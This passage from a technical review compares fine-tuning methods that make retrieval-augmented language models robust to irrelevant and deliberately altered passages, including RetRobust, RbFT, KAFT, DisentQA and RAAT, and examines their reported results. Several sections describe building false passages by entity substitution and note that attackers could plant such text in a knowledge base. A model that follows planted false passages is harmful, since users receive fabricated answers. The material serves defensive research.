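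Much of the improvement over prompting comes from fine-tuning itself, even without passages in the training data. Given random passages, the model prompted with worked examples that contained no passages scored 28.2 on Natural Questions, 27.0 on 2WikiMQA and 58.4 on StrategyQA. Fine-tuning without passages raised these scores to 31.1, 40.4 and 66.6, and fine-tuning on the mixture raised them to 33.8, 41.6 and 69.9. On 2WikiMQA, fine-tuning without passages accounts for 13.4 of the 14.6 points gained.

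Fine-tuning may help partly by teaching the model to finish its answers. In the analysis of the entailment filter, the prompted model failed to reach a final answer within five steps on 37.0% of the 2WikiMQA questions with random passages, usually because it kept repeating itself. Any training on complete solutions should reduce such failures.

### Where 1,000 examples suffice

Yoran and colleagues conclude that 1,000 examples are enough to make a model robust to irrelevant passages while preserving its performance with relevant ones. The table supports this for questions from the same dataset as the training examples, the in-domain setting that the researchers say they focused on. They report results for one training-set size per dataset, so their experiments do not show whether 300 examples would do as well or 10,000 would do better. The noise was also in-domain, because the same procedure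 produced the random and low-ranked passages for both training and testing.

The researchers did run one test of transfer. They trained a model on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested it on Bamboogle and Fermi, with a single worked example in the prompt to show the expected format:

| Dataset | Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained with top results | Trained with the mixture |
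|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (F1) | None | 40.8 | – | – |
| | Top result | 57.4 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| | Lowest-ranked | 33.1 | 39.2 | 42.0 |
| | Random | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.6 |
| Fermi (order of magnitude) | None | 29.3 | – | – |
| | Top result | 31.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| | Lowest-ranked | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| | Random | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

On Bamboogle, the mixture clearly outperformed the other two kinds of training. It beat training without passages by 7.3 points when tested with top results and by 13.8 points when tested with random passages. On Fermi, the mixture scored slightly lower than training on top results in all three test conditions. With random passages, it scored 1.7 points below the model trained and tested without retrieval.

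Bamboogle's multi-step factual questions are much like the 2WikiMQA questions used for training, while a Fermi question requires the model to write an equation and estimate its terms. The skill may therefore transfer to similar tasks but not to different ones, though two small datasets (120 and 286 questions) are weak evidence for a general rule.

The gain on Bamboogle also looks smaller when the comparison includes the untrained model. Llama-2-13B scored 47.4 with four worked examples and no retrieval, compared with 40.8 after training without passages. Training on other datasets had apparently lowered its score, although the trained models also received fewer worked examples. With top results, the untrained model scored 68.0 and RetRobust 64.7. With random passages, RetRobust led by 43.6 to 39.5, but adding the entailment fallback brought the untrained model back to 47.4, its score without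 retrieval. A developer who had only the 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA examples would have done better on Bamboogle by leaving the model untrained and adding the fallback when retrieval was poor.

### A comparison with a larger model

Yoran and colleagues tested whether using a larger model could replace this training. On Natural Questions, they compared RetRobust with Llama-2-70B, which has about five times as many weights. Without retrieval, the larger model scored 38.4, and the smaller one trained without passages scored 34.1. With the top retrieved results, RetRobust scored 45.7, while the best prompted 70B system, which used the entailment filter, scored 42.4. Yoran and colleagues take this as evidence that size alone does not make a model better at using retrieved text.

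The models in this comparison differ in training as well as size, because the researchers trained the small model and only prompted the large one. Even the 13B model trained without any passages scored 42.8 with top results, slightly more than every 70B system, so the small model didn't need training on noisy passages to overtake the larger one. Learning how Natural Questions phrases its answers may have contributed, since exact match is strict about wording. A test of size alone would apply the same training to both models.

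The prompted 13B and 70B models can be compared on size alone, and which one lost more points when given random passages at test time depended on the worked examples in the prompt. When the examples mixed top-ranked and low-ranked passages, the 13B model lost 7.6 points and the 70B model lost 7.4. When the examples contained no passages, the 70B model lost more (4.8 compared with 1.4), and when they contained low-ranked passages, it lost less (3.2 compared with 7.4). RetRobust lost only 0.3 points relative to its baseline, but the untrained 70B model still gave more correct answers with random passages when it had a suitable prompt (35.2 compared with 33.8).

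### Training selected neurons

QLoRA adds small changes throughout the network. In *Neuro-RIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead propose training only the parts of the model that process retrieved text. They look for these parts in the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large share of each layer's weights. Each unit of a block, called a neuron, computes a single number, its activation, whose size determines how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output.

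To locate the neurons, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, a passage and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer could be derived from the passage, yes or no. They used 389 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, and ran each with a highly ranked passage and with an irrelevant one. For every neuron $n$ they compared the activation $v(q)$ for the question alone with the activation $v(q, d)$ for the question and passage $d$, and computed an attribution score:

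$$\mathcal{A}(n; q, d) = \big(v(q,d) - v(q)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y \mid q, d, v_\alpha)}{\partial v_\alpha}\, d\alpha, \qquad v_\alpha = v(q) + \alpha\big(v(q,d) - v(q)\big)$$

The first factor is how much the passage changes the activation. The integral is the average sensitivity of the output probability $P$ to the activation as it moves from its old value to its new one. The researchers approximate this integral in 20 steps. If a passage raises an activation from 1 to 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the probability on average, the score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

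For each question, Kim and colleagues selected the 20 neurons with the highest scores, then counted how often each neuron was selected. They took the 130 most frequent neurons for relevant passages and the 130 most frequent for irrelevant ones. Thirty were in both groups, leaving 100 specific to each kind of passage. This separation depends on keeping only the most frequent neurons, because the initial lists contained 7,380 and 7,036 neurons and shared 6,240. Most neurons that respond to a passage evidently do so whether or not it is relevant.

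It is also unclear what the second group of neurons detects. In the printed examples, the target label appears to be "yes" even for irrelevant passages, such as a text about autism paired with a question about two magazines. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, these neurons push the model towards accepting an unsupported answer.

The neurons specific to relevant passages were concentrated in the middle layers, with some near the end. The other two groups clustered in the last three of the model's 32 layers. Kim and colleagues used this map to train in two stages:

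1. The model receives five irrelevant documents and an instruction to summarise whatever is relevant to the question. The target is an immediate end of the text. Training updates only the 100 neurons specific to irrelevant passages.
2. The model receives five retrieved documents, and the target is a summary of the relevant parts, written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Training updates the last three layers and all three groups of neurons. A mask sets the updates to the other weights to zero.

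When answering, the model receives the documents with an instruction to extract the relevant information and answer briefly. It was trained to find evidence, whereas RetRobust was trained to produce answers.

### Results against LoRA and full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. All versions use Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

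| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.1 |
| LoRA on the same data | 62.3 |
| First stage only | 61.2 |
| Second stage only | 66.4 |
| Both stages | 68.5 |
| Both stages, without updating the three layers in the second | 61.8 |
| Both stages, without updating the selected neurons in the second | 68.2 |
| Both stages, with randomly chosen layers | 63.7 |
| Both stages, with answers instead of summaries as targets | 66.8 |

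The full method beats LoRA by about 6 points, and LoRA hardly improves on the untrained model. LoRA scores depend on settings such as the learning rate and the inner dimension, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues claim that their method matches or exceeds full fine-tuning, but they report no score for a fully fine-tuned model. They do show that it trains fewer weights, about 0.53 billion instead of 8 billion, or 6.6%.

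The ablations suggest that the individual neurons contribute little. Skipping updates to the selected neurons in the second stage lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, whereas skipping updates to the three layers lowers it by 6.7. Those layers contain about 43,000 feed-forward neurons, compared with 230 in the three selected groups, so the method is mostly ordinary fine-tuning of the last three layers. The search for neurons may still have helped to choose those layers, since randomly chosen layers gave a much smaller gain, but a rule of training the last few layers might have chosen the same ones.

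Which model writes the summaries matters more than Kim and colleagues suggest. When they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, the gain over the untrained model fell from 4.8 points to 1.4 on the five datasets used for this comparison. They concluded that the method does not depend on a particular summary writer, but much of the improvement may come from learning to imitate good summaries.

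Results on a second base model were also weaker. Across seven datasets, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 60.1% to 66.3%, but it raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy only from 63.8% to 65.3%. Mistral reached 66.5% without further training when a separate ranking model reordered the search results.

The method transfers better than RetRobust did on Fermi. Kim and colleagues trained only on HotpotQA, and accuracy with Llama-3 rose on all six other question-answering datasets, including by 7.5 points on Natural Questions and 4.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also rose by 1.1 points on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. However, all of these tasks mainly involve finding facts in documents.

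To separate robustness from better reading, the researchers divided the questions by whether any retrieved document contained the answer:

| Dataset | Answer present: untrained → trained | Answer absent: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.2 → 86.7 | 20.4 → 25.8 |
| HotpotQA | 73.2 → 81.8 | 15.2 → 18.5 |
| SciQ | 71.1 → 82.5 | 17.5 → 20.4 |

Accuracy rose in both cases, but more when the answer was present. The table omits the models' scores without retrieval, so it cannot show whether irrelevant documents still do harm under the two-part definition.

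Kim and colleagues also report that the released RetRobust model averaged 56.1% on the seven datasets, about 10 points below their own model. RetRobust is a Llama-2-13B trained on Natural Questions, so the difference reflects an older base model as well as a different method. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) applied the RetRobust recipe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model's score barely changed, from 55.14 to 55.16.

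### Strengthening five neurons without training

Kim and Park modify the model without training it. They apply the same attribution formula to 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two supporting documents and eight distracting ones, and add a second criterion: a neuron's attribution must also vary from question to question, which should exclude neurons that respond to any retrieved text. They then pick the five neurons that meet both criteria most often and multiply their weights by 7.

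This small edit raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 55.1% to 58.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 54.8% to 55.7% with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Strengthening five random neurons made practically no difference, so the choice of neurons matters with Llama. This is stronger evidence for the role of specific neurons than the ablations in *Neuro-RIT* provide. However, the edit lowered Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 3.2 points.

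Kim and Park also measured the effect of noise directly in a controlled test. They gave Llama the two supporting documents for each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and added between zero and eight distracting documents, in random order. With eight distractors, the original model's score fell from 81.0% to 75.2% and the edited model's from 84.2% to 80.5%, so the edit reduced the loss from 5.8 points to 3.7. The edited model led by 5.3 points with eight distractors, but it already led by 3.2 with none, so most of the benefit came from better use of the supporting documents.

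The choice of metric can also change the ranking of such methods. Kim and Park tested PA-RAG, which fine-tunes a model to prefer well-supported answers with accurate citations. It scored 68.1% on Natural Questions when any answer containing the reference answer counted as correct, compared with 62.8% for the untrained model. When GPT-5 mini judged the answers instead, PA-RAG scored 55.7% and the untrained model 57.0%. The five-neuron edit outscored the untrained model on both measures, by 3.6 points on the first and 1.7 on the second.

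## Fine-tuning on contradictory passages

RetRobust's training data contained useful, low-ranked and random passages, but no deliberately false ones. A model should always ignore an irrelevant passage, but a contradictory one may be a correction or an error, so anyone building training data must decide which source to trust before writing the target.

*RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on deliberately corrupted knowledge bases and found that false facts and inserted contradictions were far more harmful than wrong digits in numbers.

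### One altered passage, three targets

Suppose an article reports that Steve Burton has signed a new contract to play Jason on *General Hospital*. A researcher replaces his name with Billy Miller's throughout and pairs the article with the question of who plays Jason. The middle column of the table shows three possible training targets. The last column applies the same policies to the opposite case, where the model still remembers Miller and receives the original article.

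| Policy | Burton in memory, Miller in a false passage | Miller in memory, Burton in a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the passage | Miller (wrong) | Burton (right) |
| Keep the remembered answer | Burton (right) | Miller (wrong) |
| State both | Passage: Miller; memory: Burton | Passage: Burton; memory: Miller |

Following the passage makes sense when a company's database is more up to date than the model. Keeping the remembered answer makes sense when the facts are well known and the documents are unreliable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate goals. A model can also state both answers and leave the choice to the reader or another program.

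In both columns, the model receives a passage that contradicts its memory. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) similarly argues that a model fine-tuned on new facts cannot distinguish an update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a false fact. A policy that succeeds in both columns therefore needs evidence beyond the contradiction.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether models rely too little or too much on contradictory passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models ignored altered passages about 47% of the time, and a 2024 study in which models followed a conflicting document when it was the only one shown. It attributes the disagreement to the test set-up. Models tend to follow a lone document, but when the prompt also draws on their own knowledge, the outcome depends mainly on how firmly they learned the fact. This may help explain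 why the 2022 methods described below train models to follow passages, while the 2025 methods train models to resist them.

### Following the passage

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted developers to be able to correct a model's answers by supplying a passage instead of retraining it. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), ranks a relevant passage above memory, and memory above an irrelevant passage. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $c$ the passage and $a$ the answer it supports, the targets are

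$$M'(c \oplus q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ entails an answer to } q \\ M(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers built the examples from four public question-answering datasets. They prompted T5-XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to invent plausible fake answers and discarded any that were too long or too similar to the real answer. They then replaced every occurrence of the real answer in the passage with a fake one. In a passage about where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, for example, they changed "Hungary" to "Russia" and set the target answer to "Russia (from context)". The label in brackets trains the model to report which source it used.

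When the passage was irrelevant, the target was the original model's own answer, right or wrong. RetRobust later used the correct answer instead. Li and colleagues tested that choice under the name noisy fine-tuning, and they argue that it teaches a model to ignore passages, because some targets have no connection with the text provided. The table shows how often models gave the false answer from an altered passage, on questions that all the original models could answer from memory. None of these four training sets contained altered passages:

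| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as target even for irrelevant passages | 15% | 37% |
| Original model's answer for irrelevant passages, loose test of relevance | 20% | 51% |
| The same, with a stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without the TriviaQA examples | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's passages come from a search system and may contain the answer string without supporting the answer. Removing these passages helped both models. Training on irrelevant passages can therefore make a model less likely to accept corrections, even if no training passage is false. The size of this effect in RetRobust is unknown, but its far smaller number of examples may have limited it.

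After altered passages were added to its fine-tuning data, the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM followed such passages 24 times as often as it did after noisy fine-tuning, with similar performance on ordinary passages. It also avoided copying from irrelevant passages six times as often. It hardly memorized the false answers. Without a passage, it gave them for 0.7% of the training questions, compared with 0.6% before training. The run took 15,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 480,000 examples counting repeats.

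A model passes this test by repeating a false statement from a passage. In one printed example, the trained model places David Gilmour and Roger Waters of Pink Floyd in the Rolling Stones because an altered passage does. This is the intended behaviour if the developer controls the passages, but it would help an attacker who had planted one. Li and colleagues propose, as future work, ranking several sources by trustworthiness, with some below the model's memory.

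### Stating both answers

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to write two answers in one output, one from the passage and one from memory. They started from Natural Questions examples whose passages contain the answer, such as a text on the borders of Ukraine for a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania. Each question could produce four training examples:

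| Passage | Passage-based answer | Memory-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered to name Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The substitutes were answers of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. This works only for named entities, so there were 30,653 altered examples but 85,540 of each other kind, or about 287,000 in total. The next table gives results for T5 with 11 billion weights. The last column shows how often the model gave the same answer twice when the passage was altered, so lower is better:

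| Training examples | Passage-based answer correct, original passage | Passage-based answer matches altered passage | "Unanswerable" for random passage | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered | 80.4% | 76.9% | – | 92.5% |
| Original, empty and random | 80.2% | 64.6% | 35.6% | 99.7% |
| All four | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% | 18.5% |

The model separated its two answers only when it was trained on all four kinds of example. Training on altered passages also made it much better at recognizing random ones. A model trained on the same passages to give only the passage-based answer matched the altered passage just as often as the two-answer model (85.0%), so requesting a second answer did not in itself make the first more reliable.

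The memory-based answers were much less accurate. With an empty passage, 31.1% were correct overall, but only 7.4% were correct on questions whose answers had not appeared in the training set. Much of this memory may therefore be recall of answers seen during fine-tuning. With altered passages, overall accuracy rose to 44.7%, although a false passage should not improve memory. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model used clues left in the text. For example, a passage that credits John Locke with the Pietà and the Sistine Chapel ceiling still points to Michelangelo because it names his works.

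Training a model to state both answers avoids forcing it to choose one, but a user who needs one answer still has to choose. A program could search again when the two answers disagree, provided that the memory-based answer is accurate enough for the disagreement to be meaningful.

### RbFT: the correct answer despite the passages

By 2025, researchers' concern had shifted towards models that rely too readily on retrieved text. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each dropped a correct answer from memory in more than 56% of cases when all the retrieved text was wrong. *RbFT* (robust fine-tuning; Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by always using the correct answer as the target, which trains the model to keep that answer if it already has it in memory.

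The researchers sampled 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, reserved a tenth for validation, and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to make false versions in two steps:

1. The model receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved passages, and writes a misleading answer of the same type, such as another person or place. If the correct answer contains no entity, it changes a key entity in the question and uses that.
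2. The model rewrites each passage, replacing all information related to the correct answer with the wrong one while keeping the text fluent and the style similar.

If a question asks which album contains Pink Floyd's "Time", the wrong answer might be *Wish You Were Here* instead of *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Swapping only the title in the passage could leave a release date or track list that exposes the change, so a good rewrite would alter those too.

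Tu and colleagues describe no check on the quality of the rewriting, and one of their printed examples is doubtful. The question is which Canadian city housed the headquarters of the group that took over Roden Brothers in 1953. The correct answer is Montreal, and the planted one is Toronto. The passages state only that Roden Brothers was founded in Toronto and that Henry Birks and Sons took it over, which could mislead a careless reader but does not contradict the correct answer.

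The training data also included low-ranked and random passages. The researchers replaced each retrieved passage with a defective one with probability $\tau$, between 0.2 and 1, and used LoRA to train the model on two tasks at once. In defects detection, the model labels every passage as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In utility extraction, it answers the question from a similar mixture, learning to use whatever helps and otherwise draw on memory. The trained model answers without first labelling the passages.

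Tu and colleagues tested two models with about 3 billion weights each, on 1,000 questions per dataset with five passages per question. They varied $\tau$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The table gives average EM:

| Passages at test time | Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.2-3B, RbFT | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Qwen2.5-3B, RbFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Original search results | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
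| False with probability 0.4 | 32.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| All low-ranked | 16.9 | 31.1 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| All random | 7.1 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| All false | 9.0 | 33.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

With an average of two false passages in five, the untrained Llama model lost 11.0 points and the trained one lost 4.2. When all five passages were false, the best competing method, AstuteRAG, scored 19.6 with Llama, compared with RbFT's 33.8. AstuteRAG prompts a model to reconcile its memory with the passages. The competing methods, which did not include RetRobust, did not fine-tune the answering model on these datasets, so the comparison also reflects the general benefit of fine-tuning.

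Both trained models scored surprisingly well with only false passages. They did better with five false passages than with five random ones, by 5.6 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. False passages with no clues to the right answer should help no more than random text. The altered text probably still contains clues, which is the explanation Neeman and colleagues gave for their memory-based answers. Part of RbFT's apparent resistance may therefore come from using clues that a careful forger would remove.

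### Separating detection from answering

Tu and colleagues also trained models on each task alone. Because detection by itself would have made the model worse at answering questions, they supplemented it with ordinary questions and their original search results. The EM scores are for Llama:

| Training | Original search results | False with probability 0.4 | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
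| Detection, plus ordinary questions | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering from defective passages | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Both RbFT tasks | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |

Training only to answer from defective passages produced most of the resistance to false text, but it slightly lowered the score with original search results. Adding the detection task raised that score by 5.7 points. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 41.5 when trained on answering alone and 45.4 when trained on both tasks. Explicit labels apparently help a model resist bad passages while still using good ones. The gain in the detection row is harder to interpret, because the ordinary questions may account for much of it.

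The researchers also examined how much weight the model gave each word in the passages. In three published examples, the untrained model concentrated on misleading names, while the trained model spread its attention more evenly. This fits their explanation that RbFT reduces reliance on single words, but three examples are too few to establish it.

### The risk of rejecting true updates

A model trained to reject passages that contradict what it has learned might also reject corrections. The Llama model trained with RbFT scored 48.4 with the original search results, compared with 26.5 for the untrained model without retrieval, so it must have taken many answers from the passages. But most of these were probably facts it had never learned, which a model adopts more easily than it replaces a strongly learned answer.

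The most worrying training examples are those in which every passage is false. All five passages can then support the same wrong answer while the target remains the correct one, so training rewards the model for overriding unanimous evidence. A model with outdated knowledge would encounter much the same pattern after a change of cast on *General Hospital*, when every recent article would name a different actor from the one in its training data. Tu and colleagues report no test on facts that changed after the models were trained.

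Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, define a measure that would expose this failure. They pair each question with one true and one false passage and calculate accuracy separately for each, as $Acc_t$ and $Acc_f$. The overall score, situated faithfulness, is the average:

$$SF = \frac{Acc_t + Acc_f}{2}$$

A model that can answer few questions from memory does worse on average by ignoring every passage than by following every passage. Suppose it can answer 30% of the questions from memory. If it ignored every passage, its accuracy would be 30% with both true and false passages. If it followed every passage, it could score 100% with true passages and 0% with false ones, an average of 50%. If it followed only the true passages, it could score 100% and 30%, an average of 65%.

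The method trains the model on both true passages that contradict its wrong answers and false passages that contradict its right ones. When the model's own answer is wrong, the researchers supply a true passage and have the model explain why the passage is right. They then falsely tell it that the passage is wrong and collect a second explanation. They train the model to prefer the first explanation. When the model's answer is right and the passage is false, they train it to prefer the explanation that supports its own answer. The method improved Llama-3-8B's performance by 8.9% on average, including on datasets not used in training.

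*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measures the trade-off more directly. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the better ones more probable. Some answers use the passage and others use only the model's memory. Training also adjusts the probability of the answers from memory when the passage is present, so the model can learn to give them even if the passage is misleading. For these tests, half of the training passages were true and half were false.

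The method treats mistakes from memory leniently. An answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the average reward of the answers it is compared with, divided by their standard deviation. For remembered answers given alongside a passage, training uses

$$T(A) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A > 0 \\ \beta A & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ adapts during training between 0.01 and 1, and on this dataset it settled at 0.01 within eight steps. Remembered answers that did better than average then received full credit, while those that did worse received only 1% of the usual penalty. This should favour memory, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with several conflicting facts agree:

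| Training | Memory right, passage wrong | Memory wrong, passage right |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on passage-based answers only | 46.50% | 72.20% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 without adaptive $\beta$ | 52.23% | 72.65% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.62% | 69.06% |

The full method gained 33.1 points when memory was right but lost 3.1 points when the passage was right. On single-step questions, it gained in both cases, by 3.5 points when memory was right and 1.0 point when the passage was right. According to the paper, giving more weight to passage-based answers in training closes the remaining gap on true passages and keeps most of the resistance to false ones.

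A method that loses $L$ points with true passages and gains $G$ with false ones improves overall accuracy when the share of false passages exceeds $L/(L+G)$. Across all the questions with several conflicts, Knowledgeable-R1 lowered Qwen's score from 77.36% to 75.51% with true passages and raised it from 19.74% to 37.34% with false ones, so it breaks even when about 10% of passages are false, or 1.85/(1.85 + 17.60). Across the two main models and three question types, the method improved both scores in two of the six combinations. In the other four, the break-even share was between 10% and 33%. A carefully maintained database should contain a smaller share of false passages than that, but a collection open to attackers might contain a larger one.

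These figures probably underestimate how hard it is for models to accept updates, because "memory wrong" includes gaps and weak guesses as well as firmly held outdated facts. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models are more likely to ignore a passage the further it departs from their stored knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly finds that, on tasks calling for memory, models resist implausible passages more easily. Models may therefore reject true updates most often when they are surprising.

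Depending on the training data, fine-tuning can make a model rely too much on its memory or too much on the supplied passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on answers a model already knows increases its reliance on memory. To counteract this, the paper uses training passages that contradict the model's memory, with the passage's answer as the target. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning taught models shortcuts or damaged their existing knowledge, and that models either ignored the supplied text or relied on it too much.

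Training on both true and false passages seems to help. In the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of the two raised Qwen's accuracy on questions with several conflicts from 66.39% to 77.70% when the passages were true, and from 8.06% to 21.05% when they were false. But Qwen had scored 25.82% without any passage before fine-tuning, so false passages still did harm.

Researchers in 2026 are still trying to teach models when to rely on a retrieved passage and when to rely on memory. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a model whose accuracy fell from 92.8% without retrieval to 36.0% with misleading passages. Several existing remedies recovered the answers the model remembered but substantially reduced accuracy when the passage was right. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) fine-tunes a model on records of debates between several model instances, including the points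 at which answers changed. The training rewards correct answers, whether they came from a passage or from memory, and suppresses incorrect candidates from the debates. The paper reports better resistance to misleading passages.

Directly testing whether a model can update its knowledge requires facts that really changed, because invented substitutions can contain clues that real updates lack. *ViAdminShift* (2026) does this with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Its mixed passages come from dated Wikipedia revisions or dated templates, and each was true at its date. To answer correctly, a model has to identify which passage is out of date and use the newer one in place of what it learned in training.

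## Choosing the training noise as the model learns

RetRobust and RbFT fix the mixture of passages before training starts. The right proportions are hard to know in advance and probably change as the model learns. Once a model has learned to ignore a paragraph about the Pyramids, it learns little from more paragraphs of that kind. Covering every known kind of noise also takes a lot of resources, which is why Kim planted only one kind of error in the compressor's training data. Adversarial training instead searches for the inputs that currently cause the largest errors and trains the model on them.

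### The hardest of four versions

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, apply this idea to retrieved text. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of every training question. All four include a "golden" passage, which contains the correct answer:

- Clean: the golden passage alone.
- Irrelevant noise: the golden passage and a random passage retrieved for another question.
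- Relevant noise: the golden passage and a highly ranked passage on the same subject that lacks the answer.
- Counterfactual noise: the golden passage and a passage in which a wrong entity replaces the answer.

For the Jason question, the golden passage might be the article about Steve Burton's new contract. The first noisy version would add the paragraph about the Pyramids, the second would add the Gerhardt passage, and the third would add an article altered to name Billy Miller.

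For each version $x'$, the model computes the average loss per token of the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x') = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{1:t-1})$$

Training then minimises the largest of the four losses plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and the smallest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}'_{\max} + w\,(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} - \mathcal{L}'_{\min})^2, \qquad w = 0.1$$

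Both the maximum and the minimum range over all four versions, including the clean one. Suppose the losses are 0.4 (clean), 0.7 (irrelevant), 1.1 (relevant) and 1.6 (counterfactual). The training loss is then

$$1.6 + 0.1 \times (1.6 - 0.4)^2 = 1.6 + 0.144 = 1.744$$

Differentiating the formula gives each version's weight in the update. The gradient of the hardest version has a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.24, that of the easiest has a weight of −0.24, and the other two versions have no influence at this step. Because of the negative weight, the penalty, taken by itself, rewards the model for getting worse at the easiest version, which also narrows the gap. Clean accuracy was almost the same with the penalty (83.07 EM) as without it (83.03 EM), so this did no visible harm in practice.

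RAAT also trains the model to recognise noise, using a small added layer that predicts which of the four versions the model has received. The total loss is twice $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ plus the classification loss.

### How much the choice adds

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, RAG-Bench, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question and kept only questions with at least two golden passages, which left about half of the Natural Questions test set. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000. The table gives EM:

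| Training | Clean | Irrelevant noise | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 | 43.19 |
| Golden passage only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 |
| All four versions of every question | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |

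RAAT beats RetRobust by 11.4 points on average, but only a small part of that comes from choosing the noise adaptively. Training on a fixed mixture of all four versions already beats RetRobust by 8.9 points, and RAAT adds another 2.5. The fixed mixture includes counterfactual passages, which the RetRobust recipe lacks, and has four times as many examples.

Those 2.5 points reflect the combined effect of training on the largest loss, the penalty and the classification task. Removing the classification task lowered the average by 0.5 points, and removing the penalty lowered it by 0.7. Each reduced version still outscored the fixed mixture by almost 2 points, so training on the largest loss probably accounts for most of the gain, but Fang and colleagues did not test that component alone.

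Without the penalty, the score with irrelevant passages fell from 82.73 to 79.86, while the score with counterfactual passages rose from 82.10 to 82.80. RAAT mostly selected relevant and counterfactual noise during training because these caused the largest losses. The penalty apparently ensures that the model also learns to handle irrelevant passages, which are easier.

RAAT's advantage over the fixed mixture is just as large on clean inputs as on most noisy ones. RAAT loses 2.1 points from the clean condition to the worst noisy one, and the fixed mixture loses 1.8. Choosing the noise adaptively therefore made the model more accurate overall but did not reduce the accuracy it lost to noise. The experiment did not test whether the model can answer from memory when retrieval fails, because every input contained a golden passage.

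The counterfactual result needs particular caution. A model that reads one passage naming Burton and another naming Miller can choose correctly only from memory or from clues in the text, yet RAAT scored almost as well on such inputs as with the golden passage alone. When Fang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations, inputs with counterfactual passages formed a group well apart from the other three kinds. RAAT may have learned to detect traces left by entity replacement, such as details that fit only the original name. The same replacement procedure produced the training and test passages, so detecting these traces would raise its test score.

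### Penalising variance across retrieval conditions

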